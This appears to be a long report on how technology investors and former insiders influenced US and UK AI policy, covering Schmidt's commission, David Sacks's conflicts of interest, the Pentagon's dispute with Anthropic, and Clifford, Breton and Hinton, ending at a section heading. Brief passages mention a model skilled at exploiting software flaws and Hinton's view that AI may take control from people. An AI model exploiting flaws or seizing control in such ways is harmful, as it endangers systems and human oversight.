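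The government argued that the commission wasn't an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed on December 3, 2019. According to EPIC (2019), he wrote that the government was inviting him not to read the statute literally. The commission then argued that an agency under that law couldn't also be bound by the law that makes advisory committees meet in public. McFadden rejected this too on June 1, 2020, and ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records as it went along. EPIC (2021) announced a settlement in July 2021, a few months before the commission closed.

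The records came out in batches over about a year. They included minutes, drafts, emails among staff and commissioners, and outsiders' presentation slides. One batch contained an exchange about a footnote in the commission's interim report that sharply criticized Europe's main privacy law, but the commission had blacked out the correspondents' names. An internal report on Chinese surveillance called its consequences "draconian" and described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. One outside presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and promoted wearable devices that track how long employees talk face to face. Winters argues that such presentations, including one that framed AI policy as a direct contest with China, informed parts of the final report.

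The files from the lawsuit also showed that Schmidt had submitted a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners. The commission withheld all of it, so most of what the public knows about his holdings comes from reporters.

EPIC doesn't describe any record in which a commissioner steers a recommendation toward his or her own company. This is some evidence that none did, since EPIC was looking for signs of industry influence and had emails from Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt. But commissioners who shared an outlook would not have had to lobby each other for a recommendation like the call in Schmidt and Work's letter for "shared cloud computing access" across the country. Four of them came from companies that sell cloud computing.

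The case changed how the commission worked. Its members held public meetings before they approved the final report, and critics could comment on a draft. EPIC commented and argued publicly for binding limits, but it did not persuade the commission.

### Staff at the White House science office

In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, had also indirectly funded staff at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and works on AI.

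Grassley (2023), a Republican senator's letter to the office, describes how the money reached them. A federal program lets agencies borrow outside employees whose own employers keep paying them. Schmidt Futures couldn't use the program directly because it was a limited liability company, so it gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, which employed the fellows and placed them in government. Politico reported in December 2022 that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials in this way.

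The federation had more than twenty backers for the project, so nobody can say how much of any one salary came from Schmidt. White House officials didn't always distinguish the federation from Schmidt Futures. In an internal email of August 2021, a manager at the science office wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. According to Grassley's letter, Aidinoff was a fellow for six weeks, until he became the office's acting chief of staff. Some press accounts, including The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway*, nonetheless give the impression that Schmidt paid the chief of staff's salary.

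Rachel Wallace, then the science office's general counsel, raised concerns about the number of staff with ties to Schmidt, and the legal team urged one person to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Schmidt's spokesperson told Politico that Schmidt had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements," as The Washington Times (2022) reported. That may well be true, but disclosure doesn't address the lawyers' concern about influence.

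If Schmidt hoped that funding staff would keep the office friendly to AI companies, it didn't work very well. In October 2022 the office published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for testing before deployment and for protection against discriminatory algorithms. The blueprint wasn't binding, and the fellows may have had nothing to do with it, but an office under Schmidt's control would have been unlikely to publish it.

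Schmidt may have had more effect by recommending people for jobs than through his commissions. The Revolving Door Project says he recruited Craig Martell, a computer scientist who had belonged to a Schmidt Futures talent program, to lead the Pentagon's new AI office. The 2022 defense act authorized more than $320 million for that office's activities.

### The think tank

Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 with Work and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director. Schmidt is SCSP's chair and main funder, and it is a subsidiary of his family's private foundation. The records and open-meetings laws that EPIC used against the commission don't apply to a private nonprofit, so the same leaders could continue the work without having to publish their files. An early SCSP blog post attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out)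 and "virtue signaling."

SCSP's most visible activity is a free annual exposition in Washington, where companies, officials and officers meet. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes OpenAI promoting a model newly installed at Los Alamos National Laboratory and Tesla showing its self-driving cars while Elon Musk lobbied over the rules for them. In his speech that June, Schmidt said that if he could build the US military from nothing, it would rely on surveillance drones that direct bomber drones. He said many companies at the exposition wanted to build such things, and added, "I want a small amount of the government's money to go into that industry." He also repeated a warning from the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country falling behind in AI might bomb its rival's data centers.

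In 2025 Schmidt told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the AI industry quickly needed power "in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever." At an earlier SCSP summit, he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than constrain AI. The Revolving Door Project reports that in 2026 he founded Bolt Data and Energy, which aims to build a very large network of AI data centers. Such a company would benefit directly from the energy policies he recommended to Congress. SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum computing company whose board he chairs, has spent $450,000 on federal lobbying since 2023.

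Schmidt also pays for safety research. He has started a $10 million program that gives researchers money, computing power and access to frontier models. It's a small sum next to the $125 million that he and his wife, Wendy, have pledged to their AI2050 fellowships for AI researchers, but independent researchers often can't get that kind of access on their own.

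## What did technology investors do in the US government in 2025 and 2026?

Schmidt's commissioners could only make recommendations, and Congress acted on only some of them. In 2025 a few technology investors gained much more direct influence over government decisions. The Axios article *Inside the White House's AI power center* calls two of them, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, "key architects" of the Trump administration's AI agenda. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, took charge of the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies.

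### David Sacks's two jobs

Before he became an investor, Sacks worked at the payments company PayPal with Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, then ran Yammer, a business messaging company that Microsoft bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion. In 2017 he started Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in hundreds of startups. He held a $12 million fundraiser for Donald Trump in 2024, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). When Trump's team asked him to join the administration, he agreed on the condition that he could keep working at Craft.

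He therefore became a special government employee rather than a full-time official. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published in May, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cited press reports that Trump's team had scaled the job back because Sacks didn't want to sell his stake in Craft or go through a formal confirmation. Sacks planned to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

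That September, Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked, in a letter released by Warren's office (2025). They calculated that someone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the 130-day limit on July 25. Craft said that Sacks was dividing his weeks between the two coasts to stay under the limit. That is possible, since 130 days a year is about two and a half days a week. But the Office of Government Ethics counts any day on which a temporary official does more than trivial work, so a few serious emails from California could count as a day. Nobody had published a count when the lawmakers wrote, and as members of the minority party they couldn't force Sacks to provide one.

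### What he sold and what he kept

The White House gave Sacks two conflict-of-interest waivers. One, dated March 5, 2025, let him work on cryptocurrency regulation and policy. According to that waiver, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, and the stakes he kept in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments. The other waiver covered AI and described him and Craft as selling their stakes in companies such as Meta, Amazon and xAI. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates the AI waiver to June, but the Times dates both waivers to March. If the June date is correct, Sacks negotiated a chip deal in May before he had the AI waiver.

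In November 2025 the Times published its own analysis of his financial disclosures. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through Craft, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had classed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests. It listed the rest as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services and 41 of them had AI in their names.

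The White House said that Sacks had sold or begun to sell more than 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest. That figure is compatible with the Times's count of 449 companies. The White House percentage presumably refers to value, and it depends on which companies the lawyers thought could raise a conflict. The Times counted stakes of any size, and by late 2025 almost every software company advertised some AI feature. Many of the 449 companies probably had little to gain from any particular AI policy. But the public filings omit the value of the stakes he kept and the dates of his sales, so outsiders can't work out how much he stood to gain.

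Sacks hired a defamation law firm, which sent letters to the Times while its reporters were still working on the article. He said the reporters had "willfully mischaracterized or ignored the facts," according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a report from NPR. After publication, he called the article a "nothing burger" made up of anecdotes that didn't support its headline, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said he had followed the rules for special government employees and that the job had cost him money.

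The claim about cost is plausible. Michael, at the Pentagon, kept a stake in xAI that was worth at most $1 million in March 2025 and sold it in January 2026 for at least $5 million. If Sacks sold his xAI shares early in 2025, he missed a very large gain. But the stakes Sacks kept could still have been a problem, because small stakes in young companies are the most likely to multiply in value, which is why venture capitalists buy them.

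Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. She told Loizos that the crypto waiver gave percentages of Sacks's wealth but no dollar amounts. That omission is serious because, for someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% would be $38 million, which most people would consider enough to affect an official's judgment.

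Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. But the crypto waiver, as quoted in Warren's letter, shows only that White House lawyers had consulted the office, as the law requires. They wrote that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency," meaning the White House itself. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director. In *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the campaign group Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign, but he stayed until March 2026.

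### The AI Action Plan

Whether Sacks's holdings affected policy depends on the decision. His part in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 is well documented. In January, Trump had signed an executive order assigning the plan to three officials, including Sacks as special adviser for AI and crypto. Dean Ball did most of the drafting.

The plan called for removing "onerous regulation," speeding up permits for data centers and using AI widely in government, especially in the military. It also gave CAISI a role in testing frontier models for national security risks. Much of this would have been in any Trump administration plan, since Trump wanted faster development and so did the chip companies whose chief executives attended his announcement.

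The plan's most direct connection to Sacks's holdings is in defense. It promoted American production of autonomous drones, and Sacks had stakes in Anduril, Firestorm Labs and Swarm Aero, which make drones and other military products. In September 2025 Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract for night-vision goggles that use AI. Anduril said it had worked with the Army before the plan existed, and Hoffman called military AI an "obvious idea" to include. She is right, since Schmidt's commissioners had recommended military AI four years earlier, as had almost everyone else who wrote about AI and defense.

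Sacks's conduct at the launch is harder to defend. He wanted *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with three other investors, to host the event. According to a proposal that the Times obtained, *All-In* asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events at a summit with the president. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, insisted on a second host. Hoffman said the reception never took place and *All-In* lost money on the event.

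### Chip exports

Sacks did more on chip exports than on anything else in AI policy. Five people who knew about the discussions told the Times that he worked to remove the Biden administration's limits on selling AI chips abroad, and opposed rules that would have made it hard for foreign companies to buy American chips for data centers in other countries. In May 2025 he flew to the Middle East and negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would get access to the chips. In July he and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in the Oval Office for selling chips directly to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that Sacks also opposed bills in Congress that would have restricted exports to China.

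Sacks and Huang argued that export bans push Chinese customers toward Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, and that the United States would be better off if the whole world used American technology. Sacks hadn't met Huang before taking the job. People familiar with the two men said they became close that spring and that Sacks repeated Huang's ideas in White House meetings. This looks much like the relationships Kwak describes in finance, though Hoffman said Sacks had formed his views by talking to many people.

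Sacks was not the only one who wanted the chip deal, and an account in which he alone persuaded Trump would leave out a lot. Analysts estimated that Nvidia stood to gain as much as $200 billion in sales, and the company said its main contact on foreign chip sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Trump also had interests of his own. The Revolving Door Project notes that the head of an Emirati sovereign wealth fund put $2 billion into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, a few weeks before the deal.

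The case that Sacks gained personally from the Emirati deal is weaker than the case that he influenced it. The Times suggests that spreading Nvidia's technology would expand the AI industry and so help his AI investments. But most of those investments were in startups that rent computing power, and such startups might well prefer the chips to stay in the United States, where a larger supply would lower prices. The Revolving Door Project says that Sacks held investments in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, but gives no value or date. Hoffman said that none of Sacks's holdings benefited from the deal.

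If the AI waiver came in June, Sacks negotiated that deal without it. A White House spokeswoman said that he stayed out of matters that could affect his finances until he had sold the asset or received a waiver. Her statement and the June date can both be true only if, by May, he held nothing that the deal could affect. The dates of his sales would show whether he did, but his public filings don't include them.

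### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by then, most of them about deepfakes or about disclosing how models work. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to strip Trump's tax bill of a measure that would have blocked such laws, according to BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025).

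The Revolving Door Project says that Sacks wrote the order, while NPR says only that he helped shape it. NPR adds that the White House shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, so he evidently couldn't get it signed simply by asking. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for it for months. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, where Krishnan used to work, wrote that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer."

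If Andreessen is right, this decision suited Sacks's portfolio better than the other two did, because Craft owned stakes in hundreds of startups that would otherwise have to follow many sets of rules. The benefit would be small for each company and spread across the whole industry. An order can't repeal a state law, so any benefit would depend on what courts and Congress did next.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, lobbied against Sacks at Trump's Florida club. He told NPR that he objected mainly to Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest. That seems a better criticism than most, because a sincere believer in fast AI development would take every position Sacks took, even with no investments, and Bannon's objection would apply equally if Sacks had sold all of his.

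The closest match between a government decision and a financial interest an adviser had kept was in crypto. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a value of one dollar. Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a company that works with stablecoin issuers and advertised how well its service fit the new law. At BitGo's 2023 valuation, Craft's stake was worth more than $130 million. Hoffman said that the act contained no specific benefit for BitGo, and the Revolving Door Project reports that Craft sold its entire stake in 2026. The Times could estimate the stake's value because BitGo had filed to sell shares to the public. Most of Sacks's AI companies are private and have published no comparable information.

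### Emil Michael at the Pentagon

Michael's conflict was more specific, because he owned part of a company that sold AI to his own department. In March 2025 he declared a stake worth between $500,000 and $1 million in xAI, Musk's AI company. He sold it on January 9, 2026, for between $5 million and $25 million.

IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* puts Michael's gain over ten months at $24 million, which is close to the most he could have made. Federal disclosure forms give only ranges, and the same figures are consistent with a gain of about $4 million.

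The Pentagon made two agreements with xAI while Michael held shares in the company. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In December it agreed to offer xAI's Grok models on the AI platform that its staff use, and Michael sold his stake a few weeks later. The July contracts are poor evidence of favoritism because xAI's three main rivals got the same terms. The December agreement looks more like favoritism, but private investors were putting billions of dollars into xAI at the time, so its value would probably have risen a lot without the Pentagon.

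The Pentagon maintains that Michael followed the rules. If so, the rules allowed the official in charge of military AI to own shares in one of the military's AI suppliers for months. He could have recused himself from every decision about xAI, but any choice among the four competing suppliers would still have affected it.

The dispute with Anthropic reached its peak after Michael sold his stake in xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which in effect blacklisted it. Because Michael had already sold, his xAI stake could have mattered only if he took a hard line in talks with Anthropic before January 9. His sale of a stake in Perplexity, an AI search company, came to light in September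 2026. Perplexity offers its customers Anthropic's models among others, so it had no obvious reason to want Anthropic blacklisted.

Michael has given a different reason for the Pentagon's concern. According to his account in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), defense leaders realized how much they depended on Anthropic and that they could lose access to its models. A buyer who owned no shares could have the same worry. It is less clear that blacklisting Anthropic was a sensible response to that dependence.

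Courts disagreed about the blacklisting in early rulings. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked it, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for disagreeing in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. Neither court considered Michael's investments. If Lin was right, the most likely motive was anger at a company that had defied the department, which an ethics form would not have revealed.

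### The science council

When Sacks resigned in March 2026, Trump made him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI. They include Huang, Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Safra Catz of Oracle, who had served on Schmidt's commission.

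Schmidt's commission was more mixed than PCAST, with six technology executives and investors among its 15 members. As a PCAST member, Huang can advise the president on chip exports while running the company that sells the chips. His conflict of interest is obvious, which gives readers of the council's reports some protection. But council members who want to check whether a claim about AI is biased toward the companies have hardly any colleagues without a stake in the answer.

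Sacks soon showed that he didn't need a White House office to influence policy.

### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited its release. White House staff then drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give federal agencies access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before releasing them. The National Security Agency would have made the final decision on which models qualified. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

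Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington, according to Lawfare. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) gives the fullest account of why. It cites a senior White House official, who said that Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week and had seemed happy with it. On Wednesday night he began to worry that a voluntary system might become mandatory. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff and "derailed it," the official said. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that reviews before release would slow them down in the race with China.

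This account is unusually good evidence of one adviser's influence because it includes a conversation, a date and a decision that changed within hours. Trump also gave reporters much the same reason that Sacks had given him. But the account comes from anonymous officials, who had a motive to blame a former colleague for an embarrassing reversal. Semafor credits Musk and Zuckerberg as well as Sacks, though Musk denied it, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported. Four people also told Cai and colleagues that the delay happened partly because several chief executives couldn't attend at short notice.

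Sacks's known holdings don't explain the phone call very well. The order was about the few companies that build frontier models, and he had told the White House that he was selling his shares in Meta, Amazon and xAI. His startups would have gained little from stopping the order, unless they wanted earlier access to other companies' new models. Conviction, or loyalty to friends such as Musk, seems a likelier motive.

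Sacks delayed the order only briefly. Trump signed a new version on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. Sacks praised it and pointed out that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative site NewsBusters. That clause addressed the fear he had raised with Trump, so he may have got what he mainly wanted.

### Did policy change because the investors left?

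Later in June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that might eventually cover other laboratories. The dispute led to the temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Krishnan was due to leave the White House at the end of the month. Within roughly three months of Sacks's resignation, the administration, which had campaigned against AI regulation, was reviewing models and deciding who could have them.

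If Sacks and Krishnan had been holding back tighter rules, one would expect this change when they left. But the Mythos model appeared within weeks of Sacks's departure and could have caused the same change. Mythos better explains the sequence of events. The White House took up the review order because of the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what it could do to banks and persuaded Wiles to take the problem seriously. Nobody has described an official who had wanted model reviews all along and was waiting for Sacks to leave.

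A rough comparison across policies suggests that Mythos did more to change the administration's course than the investors' departure did. The administration changed course where the new model had frightened officials, but not on state AI laws or chip exports, which had nothing to do with Mythos. If the investors' departure had been the main cause, it should have softened on those too. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council took over the campaign against state AI laws, and in June lawmakers published a draft bill to override those laws for three years. In July the Revolving Door Project still described China, not Washington, as the obstacle to selling Nvidia's chips there.

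This is only a rough check. Sacks was still involved, as the May phone call showed, and the policies on exports and state laws may have continued because they were already under way. The controls on Anthropic also had causes specific to that company. Hegseth openly disliked it, and the June confrontation began after Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds competing models, so industry influenced the security policy too.

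The departures probably affected who designed the response. Sacks wanted reviews to stay voluntary and got a promise of no licensing. Lutnick and Bessent, who both came from finance, dealt with Anthropic a few weeks later without him and produced something close to a license. If Sacks had still been running AI policy in June, he would presumably have fought the controls. He might have lost, because the officials responsible for banks and national security were alarmed by then.

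### Who runs AI policy now?

For several months nobody formally replaced Sacks. On September 25 Trump ruled out Bessent, who had led AI talks with China, for the job and said he wanted to appoint an AI adviser and create an AI force, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. A few days earlier, executives of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

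Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, lists three other members: Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. Two of the four came from the technology business. That is a much smaller share than on PCAST, but the force's members are full-time officials who run agencies or large programs and can act on their own conclusions. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

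The force was to report to Trump and Wiles. On November 6 Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller, as the White House announced in *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff* (2026). The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the eight months before that. That would mean her role began at about the time Sacks resigned, although Axios wrote in June that she wasn't usually involved in AI policy day to day. Later in November Trump replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Slashdot's *White House Replaces Cyber Director After Tech Outages* (2026).

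As of December 2026, Clayton's force is formally responsible for coordinating AI policy. It answers to the chief of staff, Miller, a political aide with no background in technology. No adviser has the position that Sacks held in 2025, though Sacks can still call the president. Of the investors who joined the administration, Michael has the most direct power over AI companies, because he negotiates the Pentagon's contracts with them.

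## Do former insiders always want lighter rules?

Several former insiders have favored more caution about AI, though people often expect anyone who made money in technology to remove rules on it, as Sacks did while in government. The British investor Matt Clifford helped set up a government institute to test frontier AI. Thierry Breton ran a large IT company and then championed the EU's AI Act. Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning that AI might take control from people.

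### Matt Clifford's summit

Clifford was 25 when he co-founded Entrepreneurs First, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* The venture capital firm introduces talented people to each other so they can start companies. In July 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. ARIA spends public money on risky scientific research, including a program to find mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe.

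His work on AI safety policy began in 2023. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* credits him with building much of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of technical specialists inside the British government. From August to November he also represented Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in preparing the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Clifford joined its advisory board the day after the summit ended.

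This was probably the most useful thing he did for safety policy. The institute gave Britain its own staff to check companies' claims about their models. Clifford shares the credit with Sunak, who wanted the summit, and with Ian Hogarth, another investor, who chaired the taskforce. Testing also put very little burden on Clifford's own start-ups. The institute mostly tests models from a few large American companies, and none of them appears among the investments he later declared.

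### The 50-point plan

When Labour won the 2024 election, the new government gave Clifford a different job. He spent six weeks that summer reviewing how Britain could gain from AI. In January 2025 the government published his AI Opportunities Action Plan and said it would take forward all 50 recommendations. Clifford became the prime minister's AI adviser the same day. Feryal Clark (2025), then a minister, told Parliament that the post was unpaid.

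The plan was mainly about growth. Clifford wanted far more public computing power, special zones for data centers, and a government unit to back British AI companies. He wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI grow, and he wanted copyright law changed to make training models easier. He also told ministers to keep supporting the institute's research. In June 2025 the Treasury set aside £2 billion for the plan, according to The Stack, and part of that money funded the institute.

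So the plan helped keep the testers funded, but Clifford didn't propose making the tests compulsory. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In September 2026 Britain still relied on voluntary commitments, and the chair of the House of Commons science committee was asking ministers whether those were enough.

It would be unfair to blame only Clifford for that. Sunak had asked him to organize a summit on the dangers of AI, while Keir Starmer's government asked him how to make the country richer. His advice seems to have depended on what he was asked. Anyone who had seen only the summit or only the plan would have had a rather misleading idea of his views on AI.

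Some people in the industry disliked how much he had decided. One told Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* that a government shouldn't let a big AI investor write its policy and then accept every recommendation on the day it came out.

### What Clifford declared and sold

Clifford had money in start-ups throughout. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists 40 direct investments, four more through a partnership, and stakes in six private funds. His holdings include Helsing, which makes military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing power.

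The register named Entrepreneurs First but not the companies it had backed. Democracy for Sale, an investigative newsletter, got the list through a freedom of information request and found that the firm held stakes in 449 technology companies. At least eight of them were involved in the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that takes money from Google and supported letting developers train AI on copyrighted work. Ministers met the group about once a month to discuss AI regulation and copyright.

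The department had also left out Clifford's role with a £40 million AI investment fund run by Hakluyt, a consultancy. According to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, Clifford had told officials about the role, so the omission was apparently theirs. openDemocracy found that another Downing Street adviser, Varun Chandra, held meetings on AI policy while he still had a stake in the same fund.

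DSIT set Clifford quite strict conditions that directly addressed what he could gain. He had to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company that had worked for the government, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement, and he did sell them. He also agreed to make no new AI investments, to stay out of public purchasing decisions, and to take no part in investment decisions at Entrepreneurs First until ten weeks after he stopped advising. Hogarth had accepted a similar price limit when he sold shares in Anthropic and other AI companies.

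A price limit is a good idea because an adviser who can't profit from a rise in a company's shares has less reason to cause one. But Clifford's limit covered only Faculty. He kept the rest of his holdings, and a plan that made Britain a better place for AI start-ups would presumably help a firm that owned part of several hundred of them.

### Five days at Anthropic and ARIA

Clifford stepped down as the prime minister's adviser at the end of July 2025 because a relative was ill (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*). He stayed on as chair of ARIA. On July 31, 2026, officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic.

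McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament in a letter that they had then decided Clifford could hold both posts if he stayed out of ARIA decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information from the company. The department's top civil servant agreed to those terms in August. Clifford's new role as managing director of international affairs became public on September 2. He would handle Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America.

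ARIA was also one of Anthropic's customers, though Anthropic said he had no part in their commercial discussions. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 4, 2026). She asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to solve.

Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on September 6 and announced it the next day. Jones (2026) quotes him in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* as saying he didn't want the job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and both accounts could be true. He agreed to the government's request to stay until November 6, and this time officials ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic while he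 was there.

Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. The arrangement reflects worse on the civil servants than on him, because they had a month to consider it and it ended five days after the public learned of it.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the move. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* (2026) argues that British start-ups must now compete with the man who was supposed to champion them against American companies. That complaint is mostly about industrial policy. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy raised a concern that matters more for safety, which is that someone who takes detailed knowledge of a government's AI policy to a company can weaken the government when it later wants to argue for caution.

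Clifford explained his move, in remarks quoted by The Stack, by saying that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects and that Anthropic takes this seriously. He may well end up asking governments for stricter laws than they want, because Anthropic has supported some binding rules. But a week after his move, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. People in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models. There is no sign that Clifford was involved in Anthropic's decision. Still, the testing he helped arrange in 2023 depended on companies agreeing to it, and he now represents one of those companies.

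### Thierry Breton and the AI Act

Breton had much more formal power than Clifford. He had been France's finance minister, and from 2009 to 2019 he ran Atos, a French company that provides IT services and builds supercomputers. He then became the European commissioner for the internal market, which put him in charge of the AI Act. The act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for risky ones, such as software that screens job applicants.

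After ChatGPT came out, negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, but these rules nearly failed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted the models' developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Breton wanted binding rules and said publicly that Mistral was defending its business, not the general interest. Cédric O, a former French minister who had become a Mistral shareholder, was lobbying on the other side. Both men had moved between French politics and the technology business, so nobody could have predicted from their careers which of them wanted the stricter law.

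Breton mostly got his way. Developers of general-purpose models must now document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Parliament had also pushed hard for rules on these models.

Breton sold his Atos shares before he took office, and a committee of the European Parliament then approved his declaration of interests by a single vote. Selling the shares dealt with the obvious conflict, but it probably doesn't explain his support for the act. Atos wasn't a developer of frontier models, so rules on them would have cost it little. Breton also wanted Europe to depend less on American technology, and the companies with the most powerful models were nearly all American. A career at the top of European industry might have made him keener on strict rules.

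### Geoffrey Hinton's shares

Hinton was a scientist, not a business executive, although Google bought the small company he had founded with two students. He worked at Google for ten years and left in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. He thinks systems more intelligent than people may take control from them, and he has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%.

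He holds no government post, so his influence comes from his reputation, which grew when he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He has used it to support legislation, including SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Soon after leaving Google, Hinton told a conference that he would keep his investment in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, partly because he had friends there. It is hard to see any sign in what he has said since that the shares or the friendships made him go easier on AI companies, though people usually expect such ties to have that effect.

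A more cynical theory is that frightening predictions help AI companies, because a product that could end the world sounds valuable. That motive is hard to attribute to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in 2026 with a widely read warning about human extinction. He left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the shares is strong evidence that he believes what he says, though it doesn't show whether he is right.

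### Do strict rules protect big companies?

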